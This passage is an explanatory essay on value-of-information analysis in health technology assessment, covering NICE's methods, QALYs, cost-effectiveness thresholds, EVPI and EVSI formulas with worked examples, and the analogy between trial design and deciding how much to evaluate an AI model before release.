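# Value-of-information analysis from health economics and the design of AI evaluations

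## The decision a trial or an AI evaluation informs

Value-of-information (VOI) analysis estimates how much it is worth paying to learn something before making a decision. It grew out of Bayesian decision theory, which combines stated probabilities with the payoff of each option. Health economists use it to judge whether a further clinical trial would be worth its cost. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) traces the formal use of VOI analysis for setting medical research priorities to work by Claxton in 1999 and Meltzer in 2001.

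Value-of-information analysis addresses a common situation in which a body has to choose between options and the evidence favours one without settling the matter. The body can choose now, or it can spend money and time on more evidence and choose afterwards. How much evidence it should buy depends on whether that evidence could change the choice. If every plausible result of a trial would leave a committee recommending the same drug, the trial is worth nothing to that committee, however much pharmacologists would learn from it. So anyone who wants to estimate what a study is worth has to write down the decision first, including the options, the value of each, and how uncertain those values are.

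Companies that build AI systems are in a similar position. Before releasing a model, they run AI evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do in order to inform a decision about it. They could nearly always test more. They can use the health economists' calculation to decide when to stop only if their decision is enough like the one a health system makes.

### How a health system compares treatments

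Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of whether a health system should use a treatment, test or device. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these appraisals, and its committees advise the National Health Service (NHS). NICE (2022) describes its methods in a manual last updated on 31 March 2026.

An appraisal starts from a document that specifies the patients, the new technology and the comparators, meaning whatever the NHS would otherwise offer. The analysis then follows a "reference case", a standard set of methods that lets a committee judge a cancer drug and a hearing implant on the same terms. Analysts count all health effects on patients and, where relevant, on carers. They count only costs to the NHS and personal social services, so they exclude lost wages. They use a time horizon long enough to capture every important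 difference between the options, often a lifetime, and discount both costs and health effects at 3.5% a year. At that rate, a year of good health ten years from now counts for about 0.71 of one today.

The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Patients describe their condition on a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D. Analysts then convert the answers into a number called a utility, using a "value set" based on the UK public's preferences. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. To calculate QALYs, analysts multiply the years spent in each state of health by its utility and add up the results.

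This depends a good deal on convention. In April, NICE (2026) opened a consultation on replacing its value set, which rested on data from the early 1990s. It had adopted the replacement by late August, according to Lamb (2026) in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the drug industry's trade association. Lamb warns that the switch could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve quality of life without extending it, even though the medicines themselves have not changed.

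To compare QALYs with money, a health system needs a cost-effectiveness threshold, the monetary value it assigns to one QALY. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, and the right threshold would reflect the health those patients lose. NICE acknowledges that it lacks the information to calculate this precisely, so it uses a range, currently £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (£100,000 for treatments in its separate programme for highly specialised technologies). Below £25,000, a committee normally goes by the cost-effectiveness estimate. As the cost per QALY rises through the range, the committee has to address how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment has to be stronger the higher the cost per QALY.

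### One treatment in numbers

Suppose patients on standard care live four years at a utility of 0.60, which makes 2.4 QALYs. On a hypothetical new drug they live five years, but side effects lower the utility to 0.58, which makes 2.9 QALYs, a gain of 0.5. If the drug adds £14,000 to the cost of treating each patient, then without discounting it costs £28,000 per QALY gained, which is in the lower half of NICE's range.

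Net benefit puts the same facts in one unit: it is the value of an option's effects minus its costs. With λ for the threshold, there are two equivalent ways of writing it:

- net benefit in money = λ × QALYs gained − extra cost
- net benefit in health = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ λ

| Value of one QALY (λ) | Value of 0.5 QALYs | Extra cost | Net benefit in money | Net benefit in health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
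| £25,000 | £12,500 | £14,000 | −£1,500 | −0.06 QALYs |
| £35,000 | £17,500 | £14,000 | +£3,500 | +0.10 QALYs |

At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the drug does harm overall. Each patient who gets it gains half a QALY, but other patients lose 0.56 because the NHS no longer has the £14,000 to spend on them. At £35,000, the drug is worth having. NICE asks for net benefit in QALYs at both thresholds and allows analysts to report it in pounds as well. Net benefit in pounds is more convenient for VOI because an analyst can compare it directly with the cost of a trial, which isn't possible with a cost per QALY.

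The analysis so far treats the 0.5 as known, but it is only an estimate. To account for this, the analyst uses a probabilistic model, which gives every uncertain input a probability distribution stating the range of values it could reasonably have and how likely each is. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the net benefit of every option, and repeats this many times (10,000 is typical). The result is a distribution of net benefit for each option, and its average is the expected net benefit. Fenwick and colleagues warn against leaving out an input because nobody has data on it, since that amounts to assuming its value is known exactly. Such an input needs a wide distribution, based on expert judgement if there is nothing better. This warning will matter for AI too.

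Suppose the extra cost of the invented drug is certain, while the QALY gain follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The break-even point, which NICE calls a "switching value", is the gain whose value equals the drug's extra cost. At £25,000 per QALY it is 0.56, and the drug has a 38% chance of exceeding it. At £35,000 it is 0.40, and the chance is 69%. A committee that used the £35,000 threshold and decided by expected net benefit would approve the drug, with a 31% chance of being wrong.

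If the extra cost fell to £2,000, doctors would know as much about the drug as before, but the break-even point at £25,000 per QALY would drop to 0.08 QALYs, and the chance that approval is a mistake would drop to about 2%. Research is worth paying for only to reduce uncertainty about the decision, which can fall even when uncertainty about the treatment stays the same.

On the standard theory, the 31% should not affect a committee's choice today. Fenwick and colleagues explain that a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who cares only about the average outcome, should take the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain it is. In practice, NICE's committees are normally more cautious about recommending a technology when they are less sure of the evidence. In theory, the uncertainty matters only to a separate decision, whether to pay for more research. VOI formulas estimate the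 value of that research by combining the chance of a wrong choice with the size of the loss it would cause.

### Who decides, and who pays for the trial

In England, several bodies share the work of choosing treatments and buying evidence, which the account so far has assigned to a single body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses a medicine if it is safe and effective. NICE then issues guidance on whether the NHS should use it. When NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has three months to make funding available.

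A regulator can approve a drug that NICE then declines to recommend. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, describes this happening to a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. The MHRA approved it in December 2025, but NICE declined to recommend it in September 2026, with a further decision due in November. Collins attributes NICE's decision to the price, which on NICE's modelling was too high for a threshold of roughly £30,000 per QALY, and gives little weight to the evidence gaps that NICE listed.

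Ministers decide the threshold. NICE could not adopt the new range until the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care directed it to, on the argument that elected governments should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. The old threshold had stood for more than two decades, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). The change affects some decisions, though perhaps not many. NICE was already recommending 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the higher range to add three to five a year. By July the UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026) put the number of additional approvals at nine. NICE confirmed that the new range also applied to appraisals already under way, which may explain why the number exceeded its estimate for a full year.

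None of these bodies runs the trials. Public funders, chiefly the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), pay for some, and manufacturers pay for others, including most of those they need for a licence. A NICE committee that finds the evidence insufficient can call for more research, but somebody else has to commission it, and NICE tells its committees to consider how likely that is. Fenwick and colleagues leave open who should do the research when the analysis shows it to be valuable. This complicates VOI because a trial has a different value for each party. For the NHS, the value is better treatment choices. A manufacturer whose drug already has a recommendation could lose a lot from another trial and perhaps gain little.

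If the NHS adopts a treatment early, it may spend money on something useless or harmful that is hard to withdraw later, and it weakens the incentive to find out whether the treatment works. If it waits, patients go without a treatment that may well be good. Fenwick and colleagues describe two options in between: "approval with research", where everyone eligible gets the treatment while a study continues, and "only in research", where only the study's participants get it. The case for "only in research" is stronger when the health system cannot recover more of the cost, as with buildings and equipment.

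### The AI release decision

A developer with a newly trained model has a comparable set of options, and so does a regulator with power over the release:

- **Release.** Anyone may use the model.
- **Release with safeguards.** Anyone may use it, but the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, filters what goes in and out, or watches accounts for misuse.
- **Restriction.** Only vetted users get the model, or only they get its riskier abilities.
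- **Delay.** Nobody outside gets it until the developer has tested more or built better safeguards.

As in medicine, delay withholds any benefits from the people who would have received them. The developer also loses revenue and possibly ground to competitors. Releasing a model too early risks exposing people to a harmful one, and how far the developer can reverse the release depends on how it was made. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access, but it cannot recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them.

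The developer can also pay for more information. The cheapest option is usually to run an existing test more times, which reduces statistical error but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A better test costs more, since it may need harder tasks, more realistic settings or a more determined effort to draw out what the model can do. The most expensive option is likely to be a trial in which some human participants attempt a task with the AI system and others attempt it without. Such a trial measures uplift, which is how much the system raises people's success compared with the tools they would otherwise use. It is the AI evaluation most like a clinical trial, because it has randomised groups and a sample size that somebody has to choose and pay for.

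Much of the HTA framework therefore has a recognisable partner:

| In health technology assessment | In an AI release decision |
| --- | --- |
| The new treatment and its comparators | The new model and the tools people already have |
| Recommend, recommend for some patients, allow only in research, refuse | Release, release with safeguards, restrict, delay |
| Sample size, length of follow-up, choice of outcomes | Number of runs, choice of tasks, effort spent drawing out abilities |
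| A surrogate outcome, such as a laboratory measurement | A score on a test |
| Patients treated for as long as the decision stays relevant | People affected until a newer model replaces this one |
| The QALY | No obvious counterpart |
| The cost-effectiveness threshold | No obvious counterpart |
| The reference case | No obvious counterpart |

NICE prefers evidence on how patients feel, how they function and how long they live. A company that has only a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for these, must show that the surrogate predicts them, and NICE grades the evidence. Biological plausibility is the weakest grade, and a consistent association in observational studies is stronger. The strongest is randomised trials in which the treatment's effect on the surrogate matched its effect on the final outcome. Even this evidence applies only to the type of treatment and the patients studied.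 An AI model's score on a test of biological knowledge, for example, is a similar surrogate for real-world harm, and a developer who relies on it needs some account of how the two are linked.

The last three rows of the table are harder. A QALY lets a committee add longer life to less pain and subtract side effects. The effects of releasing a model might include hours saved at work, frauds committed with its help and some small probability of mass casualties, and it is not obvious what unit could measure them all or where a threshold would come from. NICE can say in principle what its threshold measures, because the NHS budget is fixed and every purchase displaces another, but a developer who releases a model is not drawing on a shared budget in that way. The reference case also settles whose costs count and over what period, and a developer's shareholders and the general public could disagree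 widely on both. Finally, it presupposes an economic model that runs from the evidence to the final outcomes. For AI, that model would need inputs such as how many people would attempt serious harm and how often they would succeed.

The roles are also divided differently. In a typical NICE appraisal of a medicine, the company submits its evidence, an outside academic group reviews it and an independent committee makes the recommendation. An AI developer may design the evaluation, pay for it, interpret the result and decide whether to release the system. This avoids the problem in England, where one body needs evidence that another must fund. But the developer also earns the revenue from release, while much of any harm would fall on other people.

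## Theory: what information is worth to a decision

A study is worth as much to a committee as the expected loss from the mistakes it would prevent. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), Claxton applied the approach to health technologies and argued that significance tests have no place in decisions about which treatments to adopt. ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, later convened a task force on the method. Fenwick and colleagues wrote its introductory report, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas and algorithms.

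### Perfect information

A hypothetical treatment adds £200 of net benefit per patient, on average, compared with standard care. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that its true effect has only four equally likely values.

| True extra net benefit | Result of adopting now | Result of choosing after learning the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +£1,400 | +£1,400 | +£1,400 (adopt) |
| +£600 | +£600 | +£600 (adopt) |
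| −£200 | −£200 | £0 (keep standard care) |
| −£1,000 | −£1,000 | £0 (keep standard care) |
| **Average** | **£200** | **£500** |

A committee that has to choose now should adopt the treatment, because an average gain of £200 is better than zero. Learning the true effect first would let it avoid the two bad cases and raise the average gain to £500. The £300 difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding.

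In general, let θ stand for everything uncertain and NB(d, θ) for the net benefit of option d when θ is the truth. Then:

EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

Here "max" means taking the best option, and E means averaging over θ, weighted by the prior, the probability distribution that represents the committee's beliefs before the study. The two terms differ only in the order of these steps. In E[max NB], the committee learns θ and then chooses, and the analyst averages over θ because nobody knows in advance what the committee will learn. In max E[NB], the committee picks the option with the highest average NB without learning θ. EVPI can't be negative, because a committee that learns θ can still make the choice it would have made without it.

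If there are two options and the prior for the difference between them is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, EVPI has an exact formula:

EVPI = σ[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], where z = |μ|/σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under it to the left of −z, which is also the chance that the current choice is wrong. To derive the formula, suppose μ is positive, so the committee adopts. It loses nothing if the true difference x is above zero and loses −x if it is below. Averaging that loss over the prior gives σφ(z) − μΦ(−z), which is the same expression.

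The invented treatment now has a normal prior with a mean of £200 and a standard deviation of £1,000. Then z is 0.2, φ(z) is 0.391 and Φ(−z) is 0.421, so EVPI is £1,000 × (0.391 − 0.2 × 0.421), or about £307 per patient. This is the 42% chance that adoption is a mistake multiplied by the average cost of a mistake, £729 per patient. One study can inform the treatment of every later patient, so the analyst multiplies the per-patient EVPI by the number of people the decision affects. For 50,000 patients, EVPI is about £15.3 million.

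For the hypothetical drug whose QALY gain had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives an EVPI of about £1,330 per patient at £25,000 per QALY and an extra cost of £14,000. If the extra cost falls to £2,000, EVPI falls to £32.

EVPI can be zero even when the gain from a treatment is uncertain. Suppose the true gain is either £100 or £300, with equal probability. The average is again £200, but the committee should adopt the treatment in both cases, so a trial that revealed the true gain would not change its decision.

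### Learning one thing at a time

A committee rarely has the chance to learn everything, so analysts also calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), the gain from learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, exactly. Call the parameters of interest θᵢ and the remaining ones θ꜀:

EVPPI = E over θᵢ [ max over d of E over θ꜀ given θᵢ [NB] ] − max E[NB]

The inner average runs over the parameters that remain uncertain after the committee learns the value of θᵢ. The committee bases its choice on this average. The outer average runs over all the values of θᵢ the committee might have learned.

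Suppose the £1,000 standard deviation has two independent sources: £800 from the health effects, valued in pounds, and £600 from the treatment's cost (the squares add up to 1,000²). Learning the health effects exactly is worth £229 per patient, from the same formula with σ set to 800, and learning the cost exactly is worth £153. The total of £382 is more than the £307 for learning both, so an analyst can't add up the EVPPIs of separate parameters to get the EVPI. Once a committee knows one of them, learning the other prevents fewer mistakes.

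EVPPI is useful for deciding what kind of study to consider. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) describes it as an upper limit on the gain from a new study of the parameters in question. In this example, a study that measured only health effects could be worth no more than £229 per patient, however large it was. If costs were the main source of doubt, the hospital's accounts might be a better source of evidence than a randomised trial.

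### A trial of a particular size

Real studies leave some uncertainty behind. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a particular study of a particular size and design. With X for the data that the study might produce:

EVSI = E over X [ max over d of E over θ given X [NB] ] − max E[NB]

The inner average is over what the committee would still be unsure of after seeing a given set of data. The outer average is over all the datasets the trial might produce, each weighted by its probability under the prior. The analyst therefore has to predict the results of a trial that nobody has run. This is possible because the prior describes what the effect might be, and the trial's design determines how noisily the trial would measure that effect.

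In the normal case this takes one extra step. After the trial, the committee will act on its updated mean, which combines the prior with the data. Before the trial, that updated mean is itself uncertain. It has a normal distribution centred on μ, with standard deviation:

s = σ²/√(σ² + v)

where v is the trial's sampling variance, the variance of its estimate around the truth. Putting s in place of σ everywhere in the EVPI formula, including in z, gives the EVSI. With a perfect trial, v is zero, s equals σ, and EVSI equals EVPI. With a hopelessly noisy one, s shrinks towards zero, because the committee would pay little attention to the result.

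Suppose net benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of £10,000 in each arm. A trial with n patients per arm then has v = 2 × 10,000²/n. With 200 patients per arm, v is 1,000², which equals the prior variance, so the committee would give the trial and its prior equal weight. Suppose the trial costs £1 million to set up and £5,000 per participant. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI for everyone the decision affects, minus the full cost of the study.

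| Patients per arm | EVSI per patient | EVSI for 50,000 patients | Cost of trial | ENBS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | £96 | £4.8m | £1.5m | £3.3m |
| 200 | £193 | £9.7m | £3.0m | £6.7m |
| 300 | £219 | £11.0m | £4.0m | £7.0m |
| 400 | £235 | £11.8m | £5.0m | £6.8m |
| 800 | £266 | £13.3m | £9.0m | £4.3m |

The best trial size is about 300 patients per arm. Each patient beyond that still adds information, but it is worth less than the £5,000 the patient costs. Doubling the trial from 400 to 800 per arm, for example, adds information worth £1.5 million and costs £4 million. Strictly, the cost should also include what participants lose by taking part. Here, 300 people in the control arm each forgo an expected £200, for a total of £60,000, which is too little to matter. It could matter in a rare disease, where the trial enrols a large share of all patients.

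A study that costs more than the EVPI is not worth running, but a study that costs less may not be worth running either, because it may deliver only a small part of the EVPI. If individual patients varied three times as much, with a standard deviation of £30,000, the EVPI would still be £15.3 million, since the prior would not change. But the trial with 200 patients per arm would be worth £2.5 million and cost £3 million, and no other trial size would be worth its cost either.

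*Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (Claxton, 1999) gives four stylised examples for a new drug. In one, with a small patient population, fairly good prior information and expensive sampling, EVPI was $9.8 million when Claxton valued a unit of health at $50,000, yet the optimal sample size was zero. In another, with weaker prior information, cheaper sampling and five times as many patients, the best trial had 2,129 participants and an ENBS of $72 million. Claxton concluded that a regulator who demands the same standard of evidence for every drug will ask for too much in some cases and too little in others.

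### Patients and years

The figures for the invented treatment leave out discounting and the time a trial takes, and both matter. Suppose the 50,000 patients arrive at 5,000 a year for ten years, the results come after three years, and the analyst discounts at NICE's 3.5% rate. After discounting, the patients who can benefit from the results count as about 28,500. If the health system keeps using the treatment until the results arrive, ENBS for a trial with 200 patients per arm falls from £6.7 million to £2.5 million. It is £1.7 million with 400 per arm and −£1.4 million with 800.

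If the health system instead withholds the treatment from everyone outside the trial until the results arrive, patients during those three years forgo an expected £2.9 million. That exceeds the £2.5 million, so the committee would do better to adopt the treatment at once and run no trial. The choice between "approval with research" and "only in research" can therefore determine whether the research is worth doing.

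Analysts have little basis for choosing a time horizon. Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates*, reviewed 79 papers on the method and found that horizons of five or ten years are common and usually given without justification. A newer drug could make the question irrelevant much sooner. They also point out that the standard calculation assumes doctors will do what the evidence supports, immediately and everywhere. If doctors change their practice only when the evidence is strong, a trial can be valuable for persuading them even when the committee's own choice is fairly safe.

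### Claxton's case against the significance test

Most clinical trials report whether a result is statistically significant, which usually means that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains Claxton's argument against requiring significance before adopting a new treatment, as many people do. A health system has to give patients something, so refusing the new treatment means choosing the old one. Wrongly keeping an old treatment harms patients as much as wrongly adopting a new one, if the difference in net benefit is the same. The health system should therefore choose whichever option has the higher expected net benefit, regardless of which is current practice.

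With 200 patients per arm, the trial of the invented treatment has a standard error of £1,000, so a significant result needs an observed gain of at least £1,960 per patient. A committee that goes by expected net benefit would adopt the treatment after any result better than a loss of £200, because its prior mean is +£200 and it gives the trial and the prior equal weight. Its patients gain £393 on average. If the committee adopts only after a significant result, it adopts 11% of the time and its patients gain £151 on average. They would have gained £200 if the committee had adopted the treatment without a trial, so under the significance rule the health system spends £3 million on a trial that leaves its patients £49 worse off on average.

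The companion letter also criticizes how trial designers choose sample sizes. They normally use a power calculation to find how many patients would give, for example, an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is as large as some "difference worth detecting". Claxton objects that any improvement is worth detecting if information costs nothing, and the power calculation contains no cost. In the invented example, a trial with 80% power to detect a gain of £200 needs about 39,000 patients per arm, which is more in total than the 50,000 patients the decision affects. To detect a gain of £2,000, it needs 393 per arm. A designer can get almost any sample size by choosing the difference, and Claxton says that analysts often start from a sample size they can accept and work backwards to the difference.

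*(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) shows that changing the threshold does not make a significance test a sound decision rule. Suppose an innovation costs C, the prior for its benefit is centred on zero with standard deviation σ₀, and a trial estimates the benefit with standard error s. The significance rule is to adopt the innovation if the estimate exceeds A × s, for some fixed A such as 1.96. The expected-value rule is to adopt it if the estimate exceeds C × (1 + s²/σ₀²). These are different functions of s, so no single A makes the rules agree for trials of every size. With a very precise trial, the significance rule accepts benefits too small to be worth C.

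Ken Rice defends the significance test in *Ken Rice presents a unifying approach to statistical inference and hypothesis testing* (Gelman, 2014). He disputes the claim that decisions based on significance correspond to no utility function, and points to a 2010 paper in which he derived Fisher's tests from decision theory. His defense seems to me to answer a different question.

A committee would still have to endorse the utility function that produces the test, and a committee trying to maximize net benefit for patients would endorse a different one.

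### Objections to deciding on the average

The weakest step in Claxton's argument is the claim that the committee can't put off its decision. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* itself concedes that a health system can hold back its money and wait for more evidence. Waiting makes more sense when adoption is hard to undo. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* lists some obstacles to reversal, including the time and effort needed to change clinical guidelines and habits, and the possibility that patients will have to switch back. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* adds that when reversal is possible but costly, research alongside approval is worth less than the same research with approval withheld, because the committee will sometimes prefer to leave a mistaken approval in place rather than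 pay to reverse it.

This objection changes the rule without bringing back the significance test. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a decision-maker can pay for more information in each period. The best policy is to adopt if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject if it is below a lower one, and gather information in between. This is a little like requiring strong evidence before adopting, but the thresholds depend on what information costs and move closer together as uncertainty falls, whereas a 5% significance level is the same for every treatment.

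Risk aversion is a more direct challenge, because some committees would accept a lower average to reduce the chance of doing harm. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* proposes a rule for them that adjusts the expected value of each option for the expected loss from choosing it. For the invented treatment, the expected loss from adopting is £307, the same as the EVPI. Subtracting it from the mean of £200 leaves −£107, so a committee that used the rule in this form would keep standard care. The mathematics can't settle whether it should, because that is a question about values. The usual argument for risk neutrality is that a health system makes many decisions and the errors roughly average out. That argument is much weaker for a single decision that could end in a catastrophe.

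The objection with the largest practical consequences is that the result depends on the prior. If the committee halves the prior standard deviation for the invented treatment to £500, EVPI falls from £307 to £115 per patient, and no trial of any size covers its cost. Two experts who agree on the average effect and differ only in how sure they are could therefore disagree about whether to run a £4 million trial. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid a trial would have a reason to sound confident. Claxton suggests that regulators should police the priors. Claxton also argues that classical analysis has a hidden prior, because people read a p-value as the probability that the treatment doesn't work, which is legitimate only if they knew nothing beforehand.

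Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, prefers to avoid priors where the evidence gives only a range. He recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the committee knows only that the gain from adoption lies between −£800 and +£1,200. Adopting could cost up to £800 and refusing up to £1,200, so the committee adopts. Claxton replies in *Positive tails and normative dogs* that this amounts to maximising expected value with the midpoint of the range, here +£200, as the mean. The rule therefore relies on an unstated and undefended judgement about probabilities. If most of the evidence pointed to a loss of about £300, minimax regret would still favour adoption.

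Claxton is right that judgement is unavoidable, but that doesn't make a particular prior trustworthy. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several priors that informed people hold. If the trial is worth running under all of them, the decision to run it doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

### Calculating it from a simulated model

The normal formula needs two options and a normal prior for the difference between them. Most economic models have more options, or inputs that combine in ways that make the difference non-normal, so analysts use simulation. EVPI is easy to simulate because it requires no further runs of the probabilistic model, which already produces, say, 10,000 draws of the net benefit of every option. The analyst takes the highest net benefit in each draw, averages these maxima, and subtracts the highest of the options' average net benefits.

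EVPPI and EVSI are harder because they contain an average inside another average. The direct approach is nested Monte Carlo. For EVSI, it goes like this:

1. Draw a possible truth from the prior.
2. Simulate the data that the proposed trial would produce if that were the truth.
3. Update the prior with those data.
4. Draw many values from the updated distribution, run the model on each, and average the net benefit of each option.
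5. Record the highest average, and return to step 1.

With 1,000 draws inside each of 1,000 simulated trials, evaluating one trial design takes a million runs of the model. At one second per run, that is more than eleven days, and comparing 20 designs would take about eight months. Using fewer draws in the inner loop tends to make the study look more valuable than it is, because the averages become noisier and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, blamed these difficulties for the small number of published EVSI analyses.

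Their alternative is regression. The analyst simulates one trial result for each draw already in the probabilistic analysis, then fits a curve that predicts net benefit from the trial result. The curve's value at a given result estimates the expected net benefit after seeing that result, which is what the inner loop was for. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used this approach to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off. The analysts ran their diabetes model on 3,000 sets of inputs, whereas nested simulation with 3,000 draws in each loop would have taken 216 million runs.

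Other methods reuse the original draws in different ways:

| Method | How it replaces the inner loop | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | Predicts net benefit from a summary of the simulated data | A few numbers can summarise the data, and net benefit changes smoothly with them |
| Importance sampling | Reweights the original draws by how well each explains the simulated data | The model is slow, but the probability of the data is quick to calculate |
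| Gaussian approximation | Treats the prior as equivalent to a certain number of patients, and shrinks the estimates accordingly | The analyst wants to compare many sample sizes |
| Moment matching | Rescales the original draws to match the spread of the updated average across possible trial results (its variance is the prior variance minus the variance expected to remain after the trial) | The analyst wants to compare many sample sizes, and can afford some nested runs |

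In the Gaussian approximation, the invented treatment's prior carries as much information as a trial with 200 patients per arm, so the prior and a new trial of that size get equal weight. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016) introduced moment matching in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) extended the method so that an analyst can use results for some sample sizes to estimate the value for others.

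Rothery and colleagues advise choosing a method based on the features of the model. If net benefit is a sum of products of independent inputs, and the updated mean can be calculated with a formula, a single simulation loop is enough. If the model is fast and the updated distribution is easy to sample from, nested simulation is fine, provided the analyst checks that both loops are long enough. For slower models, they suggest importance sampling if the likelihood of the data is easy to evaluate, and regression if a short summary captures each dataset. If neither condition holds, they suggest the Gaussian approximation or moment matching.

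They also tell analysts to simulate the data as the study would produce them, including missing results and measurement bias. The formula for s assumes that only chance separates the trial's estimate from the truth. Adding patients reduces chance error, but not a bias that affects every patient alike. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a test that consistently understates what a model can do. If an analyst simulates unbiased data for a biased study, the EVSI will be wrong, and the error won't shrink as the study grows.

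An analyst can calculate VOI directly from a trial's results, without a full economic model, if the trial measures every outcome that matters and follows patients for long enough. This approach is known as minimal modelling. Some health bodies exclude costs from their decisions, and their analysts can express the value of a study in deaths avoided instead of money. Fields that have no QALY could similarly use a unit of their own. But someone still has to decide how many avoided deaths would justify the cost of the study, and it is hard to compare studies whose values are in different units.

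### When the model itself is wrong

All these calculations take the economic model as given. The prior covers uncertainty about the model's inputs, but its structure is also uncertain, including which outcomes it should count, how long an effect lasts, and whether a laboratory measurement really predicts survival. Rothery and colleagues note that analysts often ignore this structural uncertainty, which is equivalent to assuming that the model is perfect.

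Suppose the £200 average for the invented treatment comes from a model in which a laboratory measurement predicts survival. Experts now say there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, in which case the treatment's net benefit is £1,500 lower than the model implies. The average falls to −£100, so the committee should keep standard care. EVPI rises from £307 to about £415 per patient. Learning only whether the measurement predicts survival would be worth £160 per patient, or £8 million for all 50,000. That research had no value in the original analysis, because the model had no parameter for the link. The recommended study would instead have been a trial with 300 patients per arm. If that trial recorded only the laboratory measurement and not survival, it couldn't reveal the problem however many patients it enrolled.

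Leaving out structural uncertainty can also make research look too valuable, for example if the model omits a side effect so serious that no plausible trial result could justify adoption. An analyst can't correct for the omission with a standard discount.

Rothery and colleagues list four ways to account for structural uncertainty. An analyst can report results under several alternative models, which shows whether the answer changes but not how much weight to give each model. Adding a parameter that switches between assumptions, as with the 20% above, lets the analyst calculate an EVPPI for the structural question. Model averaging weights several complete models by their fit to the data or by expert opinion. Finally, the analyst can directly estimate how far the model's output might be from the truth, even with perfect inputs.

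The last three all depend on probabilities that somebody has to supply, often with little data. Rothery and colleagues regard the methods for valuing research on structure as underdeveloped. The calculation also includes only alternatives that somebody has thought of. A mechanism that nobody has imagined gets no probability, so the calculation assigns no value to the study that would have discovered it.

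## Pilots, reviews and manuals: use by health agencies

British health bodies tried VOI analysis on their own research decisions twice in the early 2000s. The first attempt was in the NHS HTA programme, a public fund that commissions studies the health service needs. Its expert panels sort through suggestions from clinicians, patients and others. For the promising ones, staff write a "vignette", a short summary of the clinical problem and the existing evidence. The panels recommend topics based on these vignettes, and a strategy group decides which ones to advertise to researchers.

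*A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) added VOI analyses to three topics from the 2002–03 rounds. One topic, manual chest physiotherapy, needed two analyses because it covered both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease. The researchers had hoped for topics that already had a systematic review, a completed assessment for NICE and a good economic model. None of the topics had all three, so the pilot was a fairly hard test of whether the method was practical.

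| Decision | Best option at £30,000 per QALY | EVPI over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual therapy for children with asthma, at home | Massage by parents | £14.5m |
| Manual therapy for children with asthma, in hospital | Physical therapy | £1.2m |
| Manual therapy for adults with asthma | No manual therapy | £0 |
| Chest physiotherapy for adults with COPD | No physiotherapy | £0 |
| Screening for a second eye with macular degeneration, better starting vision | Weekly self-screening | £7.0m |
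| The same, worse starting vision | Weekly self-screening | £18.3m |
| Long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections | Depends on the child | £4.6m |

A trial of chest physiotherapy for COPD had no value to the NHS, even though a systematic review had found too little evidence to support or refute the treatment. In the model, the best technique added about 0.0009 QALYs over a month, worth £27, but cost an extra £210, and no plausible trial result would close that gap.

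Research funders have often ranked topics by the burden of disease, which would put COPD near the top. Claxton and colleagues object that a disease can do great harm without any particular treatment decision being in doubt. But their value-of-information estimate of zero depends on the model, which counted benefits only through a measure of lung capacity because no data linked the other trial outcomes, such as clearing mucus, to quality of life.

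### One analysis in full: antibiotics for children

Children who keep getting urinary infections can take a low dose of an antibiotic every day for years, or a short course each time they fall ill. The pilot compared short courses with three years of daily trimethoprim, nitrofurantoin or cotrimoxazole. It covered eight groups of children, divided by sex, age (one or three) and whether they had mild reflux, in which urine flows back from the bladder towards the kidneys.

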